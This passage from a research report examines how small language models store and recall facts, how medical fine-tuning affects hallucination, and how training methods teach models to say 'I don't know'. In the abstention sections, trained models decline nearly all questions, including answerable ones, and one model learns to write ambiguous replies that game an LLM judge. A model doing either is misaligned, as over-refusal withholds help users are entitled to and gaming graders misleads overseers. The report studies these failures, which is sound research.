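which leaves out answers that are only partly right or do not address the question. A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the original text. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions. A model that names Paterson every time but attributes his band's formation to Deacon Blue has therefore encoded the fact but does not know it.

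Calderon and colleagues ran the closed-book questions both with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate thoughts before answering, and without it. They tested encoding only without reasoning, because a reasoning model might work out a fact it had not stored.

### Missing facts and failed recall by model size

The strongest models in the test had encoded nearly everything but could not recall all of it. The Gemma 3 models, which are much smaller, had a different problem. These are the results without reasoning, with some columns calculated from the published figures:

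| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2% | 40.2% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 33.7% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 74% |

Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy holds for the large models, but the small ones mostly lacked the facts. Missing facts made up 86% of the 1B model's failures and 64% of the 4B model's. Failed recall became the more common problem only at 12B.

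The small models were also worse at recalling the facts they had encoded. Among encoded facts, the share that Gemma could recall rose with every step in model size. The paper argues that a larger model does not necessarily have better access to its facts, since failed recall accounts for a growing share of errors as models grow. But that share grows largely because larger models encode more facts, so fewer of their errors come from missing ones.

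Large and small models differ in the same way on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled only 63% of the rare ones, compared with 85% of the popular ones. In the Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters, the gap between rare and popular facts was not substantially larger in recall than in encoding, so many of the rare facts were missing from the models.

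### Asking the question in reverse

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B, a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They used invented celebrities, so the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), one training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The reverse task is to name her when given the film.

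In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But with multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had learned the link in both directions but failed to recall it in reverse.

A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, because the model can sometimes find the answer by elimination. For example, one of the four options for Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question rules out. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of guessing in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, which had to match words to definitions. When a plausible wrong word replaced the right one, the models chose it 28 to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. When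 the right word was available, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement, so they were not only guessing.

Training experiments suggest that the reverse fact may not be stored at all. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on facts stated mostly in both directions, then tested it on the reverse of facts it had seen in only one. With ordinary next-word training, it got almost none of them right. Accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 45% when each training sentence followed a copy with some words hidden, but fell back to zero if the name that the reverse question asked for was never hidden. The model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that learning both directions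 takes as much capacity as learning unrelated facts.

Both accounts could be right about different facts. A fact on Wikipedia may appear in the opposite order on other web pages, but a company's manual may be the only source for a fact and state it in only one order. A company should therefore include both orders in its training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) automated this by also training on each text with its word order reversed but its names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

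Reversal is a secondary problem for small models answering general questions. When these models failed on a WikiProfile fact, they most often failed in both directions, not just in reverse.

### How much reasoning recovers

Reasoning helped the large models much more than the small ones. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The Gemma models had no such training, and prompting them to think step by step recovered only 4% of such facts at 1B parameters, 11% at 4B, 18% at 12B and 21% at 27B. The difference between Gemma and the other models may therefore come from training as well as size.

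Even these small gains are somewhat overstated, because they do not subtract facts that a model got right without reasoning but wrong with it. When prompted to reason step by step, the three larger Gemma models answered more questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, but they answered fewer questions correctly on almost every attempt.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model may be able to produce a right answer, but not reliably. The researchers took general-knowledge questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly and let it reason about each one 16 times. For 59% of the questions, at least one attempt was correct. But the researchers needed the official answer to identify the correct attempt, and a user would not have that answer.

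In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions that need no working out. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one test still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A larger part comes from recalling related facts, which make the answer easier to find. When they extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt, the model kept most of the benefit with reasoning switched off.

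The model can also invent the related facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be false. The smallest model studied had 32 billion parameters. A small model probably has fewer true facts to draw on, so reasoning may be riskier for it.

### Stored facts and good guesses

A model might complete a Wikipedia passage by guessing from the context. The passages average 116 words, and Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude any that made the answer too easy. For example, "South Africa" is listed in their instructions as a bad choice for the missing answer after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. But "tennis player" is listed as an excellent choice after "British professional". A later minimum-length rule would have removed that passage, though similar ones may remain.

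A small hint can help a model correct a wrong answer. When Sok and colleagues supplied only the first token of the right answer, Gemma 3 1B corrected 33% of its errors on general-knowledge questions and Gemma 3 4B corrected 41%. Every answer had at least two tokens, so the models still had to supply the rest. But a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without having known it.

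To separate guessing from recall, the researchers compared how models continued from the right first token and from a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. Models that were only guessing should have continued both with equal confidence, but four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were more confident after the right token on 60 to 67% of questions. They seem to have recognised some of the answers, although the right token also gave them information.

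A whole passage can contain far more information than one token, so the WikiProfile figures for encoded facts are probably somewhat too high. If so, small models are missing even more facts than the table shows. However, counting partly correct answers as correct raises the encoded share from 14% to 22% for Gemma 3 1B and from 43% to 48% for the 4B model.

The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and recall. A model has to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for knowledge. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would count as encoding 96% of facts and knowing only 41%, although all the tests were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller but still matters. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts by the full definition, but only 17% when just the direct questions counted.

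### Testing a model before and after training

A small model trained intensively on one subject may encode nearly all of its new facts and still be unable to recall them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a 410-million-parameter model 1,000 invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one version of the model had learned other capitals in that form only. Another had learned them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Neither had seen any of the last four prompts below:

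| Prompt | Earlier facts in one form | Earlier facts in five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |

So asking one question per fact cannot show whether a model has retained its training accurately. Depending on the wording, the first version would seem to have learned everything or nothing. Training it four times as long on the new capitals did not help with the last prompt. But adding one fixed vector to its internal state just before the answer raised the score on that prompt from 0 to 92%, which shows that the facts were in its weights.

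Calderon and colleagues found that wording had no significant effect, probably because their models had seen many kinds of question and both wordings tested were ordinary questions. Varied wording also helps a model link a fact to its subject. But Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a company does not need to rewrite every fact in every form. Practice with different forms carried over to new facts, and even practice on currencies raised the score for capitals on the last prompt to 90%.

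Tests of knowledge injection often do not separate encoding from recall. *KItCAT* (2026), for example, judges whether Mistral-7B has absorbed a set of documents by its answers to the questions supplied with each dataset. A company could adapt the WikiProfile procedure to its own documents:

1. Choose a sample of facts and prepare a cut-off passage, two direct questions and two reverse questions for each. Reverse questions may need extra detail so that only one answer is correct. Keep all the test questions out of the training data.
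2. Test the original model, several times per question. If it can already complete a passage, it either knew the fact or guessed it. A model that had never seen the Norvik pump manual might still guess that the P4 replaced the P3.
3. Train the model and repeat the test, leaving those passages out of the count of newly encoded facts.

If the trained model cannot complete a passage, it probably never stored the fact and needs more training on it. If it completes the passage but fails the questions, training text that varies the wording or states the fact in both orders would be a better remedy. The company should also test some older facts. When the model can no longer answer questions about one of these, the passage test helps show whether interference has damaged the fact or the model has only lost access to it.

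Grading has to allow for changes in style. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after, and found that most of the failures were mismatches in format or length rather than wrong names.

A company that wants to measure hallucination must also change how WikiProfile treats refusals. The grade excludes them, so a model that declines seven out of eight times and answers correctly once gets a perfect score, while one that declines all eight times gets no grade. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show how often a model that fails to recall a fact gives a false answer instead of declining.

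## Medical models compared with general models

Developers have trained small models on millions of medical articles, which is a larger test of domain training than invented facts or a few hundred documents. If learning a subject prevented hallucination, these models should make fewer false statements about medicine than general models do.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found the opposite when they tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma 3 models, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that most medical hallucinations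 come from poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

However, some of the general models were far larger than the medical ones. The gap could come from size, specialisation or both, and four medical models are too few to separate their effects.

### What the seven tasks measure

The tasks come from an earlier benchmark, Med-HALT. Three test reasoning. The model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer to an exam question is right, identify when none of the listed options is correct, and identify a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of the medical literature. In one, the model receives an article's number in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and has to give the title.

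Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, even if it states no false fact. On these tasks, however, a hallucination is mostly a wrong answer. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, a program added one point for each answer that matched the official one and subtracted a quarter point for each that did not.

The general models listed in that version included GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 600 billion parameters. The medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, all descended from Meta's early Llama models.

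The memory tasks particularly disadvantage small models. A model cannot work out an article's title from its number, so without internet access it must have memorised the pair. Larger models memorise more of these obscure facts, though few doctors would ever need them.

### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning

Physicians attributed 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the timing of events, which is part of the evidence for the paper's conclusion. According to the first version of the paper, seven annotators with medical training read answers about 20 published hospital cases. The models had to put the events of a case in order, explain the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. One answer wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's findings in the emergency department.

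This is weak evidence about why medical models hallucinate, because all five models in that exercise were general ones. They were also given the case report, so gaps in their knowledge were less likely to matter, and one of the three tasks was about timing. The first version interpreted the same kind of data differently, suggesting that the models were relatively good at diagnosis and had more trouble extracting details and dates from the text.

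Missing knowledge is probably a bigger problem in small models. Most of Gemma 3 4B's failures in Calderon and colleagues' tests came from missing facts, and Google built MedGemma 4B from that model.

Kim and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucination. But Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report that the same kind of prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 5.7% in tests of the 4B and 27B versions. In Calderon's tests, small models recovered few stored facts by reasoning. Poor reasoning may well explain many of the strongest models' remaining errors, but it has not been shown to explain the gap between these models and the medical ones.

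### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared seven medical language models, most of which are now old, with the models they were adapted from, so the two models in each pair were the same size. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were statistical ties.

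The models varied widely around the average. The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), reports that Meditron-7B did significantly worse than its base model in 76.9% of comparisons, and BioMedGPT-LM-7B did so in 92.3%. Only one of the seven medical models improved significantly both with and without worked examples.

Some of these losses may reflect the format of the answers rather than their medical content. A few of the medical models gained more when the researchers restricted the output to valid options. Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, asked models to reply with a single letter and marked anything else as wrong. Llama 3 followed this instruction 85.9% of the time. Its medical versions followed it much less often, and some never did. Llama 3.1 and its medical versions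 followed it consistently, so comparisons between them are more informative.

Domingo-Aldama and colleagues also trained their own medical models, called Marmoka, from Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 26 billion words of English medical text, nearly all of it from PubMed, and about 900 million words of Spanish. On English exam questions, neither Marmoka nor the other medical models were consistently better than Llama 3.1. This was still true when the researchers shuffled the options, or replaced the correct one with "None of the others" to test whether a model could reject the remaining medical answers, which were all wrong.

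Marmoka did better than Llama in Spanish, although the Spanish collection was less than a twentieth the size of the English one. This is most likely because Llama had more left to learn in Spanish. It had probably been trained on much of the English medical literature already, so training on it again added little. The Spanish result doesn't show how much of the gain came from medical knowledge and how much from better Spanish.

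### Sounding medical before knowing more

The most detailed matched test so far also used a language other than English. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved each model at 18 points during training and blended its weights with those of the original so that it would still follow instructions.

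They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice exams. For the quality of longer answers, GPT-5-mini compared each model's replies to 216 medical requests with the original model's replies. These ratings improved faster than the exam scores:

| Measure | Training tokens needed for 90% of the total gain (median) |
|---|---|
| Preference for the new model's answers | 1.7 billion |
| Change in word choice | 1.9 billion |
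| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion |

Only six models had clear enough curves to compare the first and last rows directly, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). However, separate ratings suggest the same difference, with scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelling off early while scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training.

For a while, then, a model can sound more like a doctor without knowing much more medicine. Users may take the right vocabulary as a sign that the facts are right. A company that judges its model by how good the answers seem could also stop training too early.

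A third test, HealthBench, uses health conversations and criteria written by physicians. On the 180 conversations Doll and colleagues used, only two of the eight models ended above their starting scores. Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and Qwen3-0.6B from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.05. The three larger Qwen3 models ended below their starting scores. With so few conversations, small changes may be noise, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

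The 7B and 0.6B models also had the clearest gains on the exams, so scores on the physicians' criteria seem to depend more on knowledge than on style. Doll and colleagues did not test whether training changed how often a model declined to answer.

The training method may be partly responsible for the weak results. Training used each document once, in its original wording, whereas the successful experiments on adding rare facts used many exposures or many rewritten versions. Blending the weights may also have removed some of what the models had learned. An earlier paper from the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), cites evidence that further pretraining can do harm when the new text differs too much from a model's original data.

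Doll and colleagues themselves doubt that continued pretraining alone is the best way to make a model more accurate, and suggest adding retrieval.

### Where medical training helped

The evidence from MedGemma's developers is more favourable. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares MedGemma with the Gemma 3 models it was built from, on kinds of data absent from its training. Scores rose by 2.6 to 10% on medical questions about images, by 15.5 to 18.1% on identifying findings in chest X-rays, and by 10.8% on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Google also reports that MedGemma kept Gemma 3's general abilities.

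These gains are evidence that medical training can work, but mostly for images. Google trained the image encoder on more than 33 million medical images paired with text. It added no text-only medical data to the pretraining, because Gemma 3's original data was already so large and varied. The text-only part of MedGemma's medical training consisted of about 400,000 questions, half of them synthetic, with answers and word probabilities from a larger model. MedGemma's results therefore cannot show whether training on a large volume of medical text makes a small model hallucinate less.

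MedGemma may hallucinate less than Gemma 3. In Jung and Gonen's tests with invented terms, MedGemma 4B did much better than Gemma 3 4B, while BioMistral 7B, which was further pretrained on medical articles, did somewhat worse than its base model. Training on a larger model's answers may have made MedGemma more cautious, but one model trained each way is not enough to tell.

Medical training can also improve one ability and leave another unchanged. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model larger than the small models covered here. The model scored more than 20 points above its base model, Gemma-4-31B, on a difficult version of HealthBench, which tests models on health conversations, but its scores on four multiple-choice tests stayed within 0.26 points of Gemma's. Shanzhi-M1, another medical model of similar size, scored much higher than Gemma on the same version of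 HealthBench (44.7 compared with 23.8) but much lower on a hard medical exam (19.3 compared with 58.6).

### More accurate and less reliable

*MedVH*, a benchmark with six types of hallucination test, covers medical models that take images and were fine-tuned on small datasets. These models did better than general models on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more.

A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), compares models of the same size. LLaVA-1.5 beat the medical LLaVA-Med at seven billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at four billion. The general model did better on all five kinds of medical image. The second comparison does not show whether medical training caused the difference, because MedGemma was built from Gemma 3, not Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL might be better than Gemma 3 at resisting misleading questions about images.

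### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare a base model with a copy given further medical training, so that size and original training data were the same. Ideally, the researchers would also train a second copy on general text for just as long. Marmoka's developers, for example, mixed in general instructions generated by Llama 3.1 70B to prevent forgetting, 1.4 million of them for the English version. Any difference between Marmoka and Llama 3.1 8B could come partly from those instructions.

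Both models would also need suitable prompts and the same settings for choosing words. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents a newer 4B version. In its tests, Google set MedGemma to always pick the most likely next word, but ran the other models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 VL 4B, with their default settings, which usually involve some randomness. This difference could have led the other models to get a few more answers wrong.

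The last requirement is that models can decline to answer without losing out to models that guess. Kim's original scoring rule fails this test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each. If it guesses on the other 60, it will get about 15 of them right and 45 wrong, and its average score will be

(55 × 1 − 45 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.44

If the model declines all 60 questions, it loses a quarter of a point for each, because a refusal doesn't match any official answer, and it scores 0.25. It would score only 0.40 even if declining carried no penalty. A medical model that had learned to decline when unsure would therefore score lower than one that made 45 false statements.

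Jung and Gonen's comparison of MedGemma with Gemma 3 comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the models have the same origin and size and can respond that a term is unfamiliar. But every term in that test was invented, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Adding questions about real but obscure drugs and diseases would show whether MedGemma distinguishes real terms from invented ones or just declines more often.

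## Training a small model to say it does not know

A model that declines more questions makes fewer false statements, but it becomes more useful only if it declines the ones it would have got wrong. Pretraining doesn't encourage this because the text is full of answers, and most tests don't because they give no credit for saying "I don't know".

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains mathematically why pretraining produces false answers even when the training text contains no errors. It extends a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from other information. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. If users ask about people roughly as often as the text mentions them, a newly pretrained model should give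 a false date at least 20% of the time.

The connection between single mentions and errors comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many of the species in a butterfly collection appear only once, the collector has probably missed many others. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements are single mentions, about a fifth of future questions will probably concern people whose birthdays are not in the text.

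The model could reply "I don't know" to all of those questions. But pretraining rewards it for matching the text, and a text that brings up someone's birthday usually gives the date. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of single mentions, N is the number of statements in the training text, and E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, compares how often the model gives answers it considers likelier than 1/E with how often those same answers occur in the text. It is normally small after pretraining. A model that declined every unfamiliar question would have a large δ, so the theorem does not rule such a model out. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

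The N term weakens the bound for small, specialised collections. If s is 20% and the text contains 100 million statements, the bound is about 18%, minus δ. With a million statements it is about 8%, minus δ. With 10,000, the N term alone is 90%, so the bound is below zero and gives no information. The theorem therefore explains errors after general pretraining better than it explains errors about one company's manual.

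Rewriting documents does not solve the problem either. If a company rewrites every document 100 times, no fact appears only once, but facts missing from the originals are still missing. The theorem assumes that each training statement is a fresh random draw, whereas a rewrite repeats statements already drawn.

### When a guess is worth making

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when it does not know, but developers want good benchmark scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

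The paper proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the test should therefore set k at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for 50% confidence, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but by its own formula that would set the threshold at 67%.)

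For example, suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 questions, a 60% chance on 30 others and a 10% chance on the last 30. Its expected score depends on which ones it answers:

| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 59 | 18 | −64 |
| The 70 with at least a 60% chance | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| The 40 with a 95% chance | 38 | 36 | 32 |

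The best policy for when to answer depends on the penalty for a false answer. A company could choose the penalty by deciding how many correct answers it would give up to avoid one false answer.

All this depends on the model having a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Pretraining can provide one. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

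Some rankings now take refusals into account. According to Raschka, the latest version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a knowledge test and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. If the index simply adds the two weighted scores, a small model that gets 15% of the questions right and 50% wrong would raise its score by answering another question only if it were at least about 47% sure of the answer.

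### Knowing more and guessing less

Small models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. *KGHaluBench* prompts a model for a short overview of a randomly chosen subject, including three specified facts. A program first checks whether the reply matches a reference description of the subject, then checks the three facts. Replies from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the description equally often, but Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often because it hardly ever declined to answer.

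Even in the matching replies, about 52% of the requested facts were wrong or missing for both models, so each model supplied only 18 or 19% of all the facts requested. Llama's overall accuracy score was still much higher, at 28.9% compared with 19.5%, almost entirely because the scoring gives a refusal one of the three available points.

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test used in the Intelligence Index, has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. Its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculate the main score as

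100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, while partly correct answers and refusals score zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. In the original 2025 results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) were not reliably lower. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored better overall than other models of its size and some larger ones.

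Newer small models show the same separation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) give these scores, all with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Parameters | AA-Omniscience score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | −24 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | −20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | −45 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | −56 |
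| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | −42 |

The 31-billion-parameter Gemma did much worse than the small Gemma models, while the largest Qwen did better than the smaller ones. Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%, so it gave false answers to about 70% of all questions. If Gemma 4 E4B also answered 12.8% correctly, its score of −20 would mean that it gave false answers to only about 33%.

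These scores date from spring 2026. In October, a new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with these. Even among the strongest models, the most accurate one does not have the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

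### Examples that answer "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning on questions with "I don't know" as the answer, but choosing the questions is difficult. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, trained Llama-2-7B for a competition that deducted a point for each wrong answer. They kept the original answers to comparison questions, yes-or-no questions and questions with a false premise, such as one about a rap album Taylor Swift never made. They replaced all other answers with "I don't know".

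Chen and colleagues' method won first place for false-premise questions with a score of 64.6%, but its overall score was only 0.096 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose the refusals by type of question, without checking what the model knew. A model trained this way can learn to decline every question of a given type, including those it could answer.

Another method, R-Tuning, first tests the model, then trains it to say "I don't know" only to questions it answers unreliably. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B, using training questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. On new questions from the same collection, wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%.

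The share of correct answers fell more on other subjects. On biomedical questions, it fell from 55.8% to 27.9%. On multiple-choice science questions, the model declined to answer 88% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. It had apparently learned to be cautious about unfamiliar kinds of question, including ones it had previously answered well.

### How three rewards can lead to total refusal

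Reinforcement learning does not require prepared examples of refusals. The model generates answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the only reward is for correct answers, the model learns to guess. With this reward, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 56.3%, but it never declined to answer, so the other 43.7% of its answers were wrong.

A method called TruthRL uses three rewards instead: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These match the AA-Omniscience scoring and should favour answering above 50% confidence. In practice the training can go wrong, because it compares answers to the same question with each other. The model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets an advantage

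A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives seven wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and refuses once, with a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. In this group, the advantages would be almost the same for any refusal reward above −1, even −0.99, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap between the two rewards.

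Gao and colleagues found that early in training, groups that mixed wrong answers and refusals, with no right answers, outnumbered the other groups that affect how often the model declines. The model therefore learned to decline before it learned to find more of the right answers. With batches of 64 questions, Llama soon declined every question. All eight answers to each question then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model could learn nothing more.

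Larger batches avoided complete collapse, but accuracy still fell substantially. The final three-reward version of Llama answered 34.9% of Natural Questions correctly, down from 38.7%, and 39.0% of the biomedical questions, down from 55.8%. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83% of Natural Questions and got 11.9% right, about half as many as before.

### Rewards that depend on what the model can answer

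KARL, Gao and colleagues' own method, changes the rewards according to whether the model seems able to answer:

1. The model answers a question eight times, and a larger model checks the answers.
2. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals both earn −1.
3. If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.
4. In the first stage of training, only half of the questions use these rewards. The other half reward correct answers alone, so groups without any correct answer give no push towards refusal.
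5. In the second stage, all questions use the rewards in steps 2 and 3.

The model makes new attempts throughout training, so the boundary between questions it can and cannot answer can move as it improves. The next table compares the methods on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns apply the penalties from the earlier example, calculated per 100 questions.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
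|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Refusal examples (R-Tuning) | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL removed more than two-thirds of the false answers while slightly raising accuracy, and none of the other methods did both. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy much further, but it also left more false answers. Per hundred questions, the model trained with KARL gave 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer false ones than the model rewarded only for correct answers. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a false answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good.

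KARL is not cautious enough for uses where false answers do serious harm. On Natural Questions, models trained with the three fixed rewards score higher than the KARL model once the penalty for a false answer exceeds 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the KARL model would score lower than a model that declined every question.

The reward rule probably explains this. Imagine a question that the model gets right in a fraction q of its attempts, and suppose seven of the eight attempts are answers. Going by the rewards alone, answering on the eighth is better than declining if

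q > (1 − q)⁷

which is true for q above about 0.2. KARL therefore encourages the model to answer when it is right only about one time in five, compared with one time in two for the three fixed rewards. This leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the real threshold may differ.

Qwen2.5-7B also improved, but by less. Its wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 44.5% to 24.2%, and its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 26.3%.

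### Subjects outside the abstention training

KARL generalized to other subjects much better than training on refusal examples did. On the biomedical questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its correct answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. The training questions came only from Natural Questions, so the model seems to have learned to respond to a general sign of uncertainty rather than to particular topics. On TriviaQA, where the questions are easier, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and wrong answers fell by 18.5 points.

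The effect on reasoning was also small. On the BBH tasks, KARL reduced Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 62.5%, while the three fixed rewards reduced it to 53.4%.

The scoring may make all these models look somewhat more honest than they are, because a program counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as a refusal, without checking the rest. When asked what would happen after farmers drove away the hawks that ate their chickens, the model trained with three fixed rewards replied that the chicken population would probably increase, but that it didn't know the exact outcome. This counts as a refusal, even though the reply includes a prediction that differs from the official answer, which was that mice and rats would increase. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because, when a language model also judged which replies were refusals, the trained model learned to write ambiguous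 answers that could pass as either correct or uncertain.

A company should also include plenty of training questions that its model cannot answer. KARL barely taught Llama to decline when it used questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, and 51% of the trained model's answers on the usual test were wrong. The results were close to those in the table when the original model got the training questions right only about 10% of the time.

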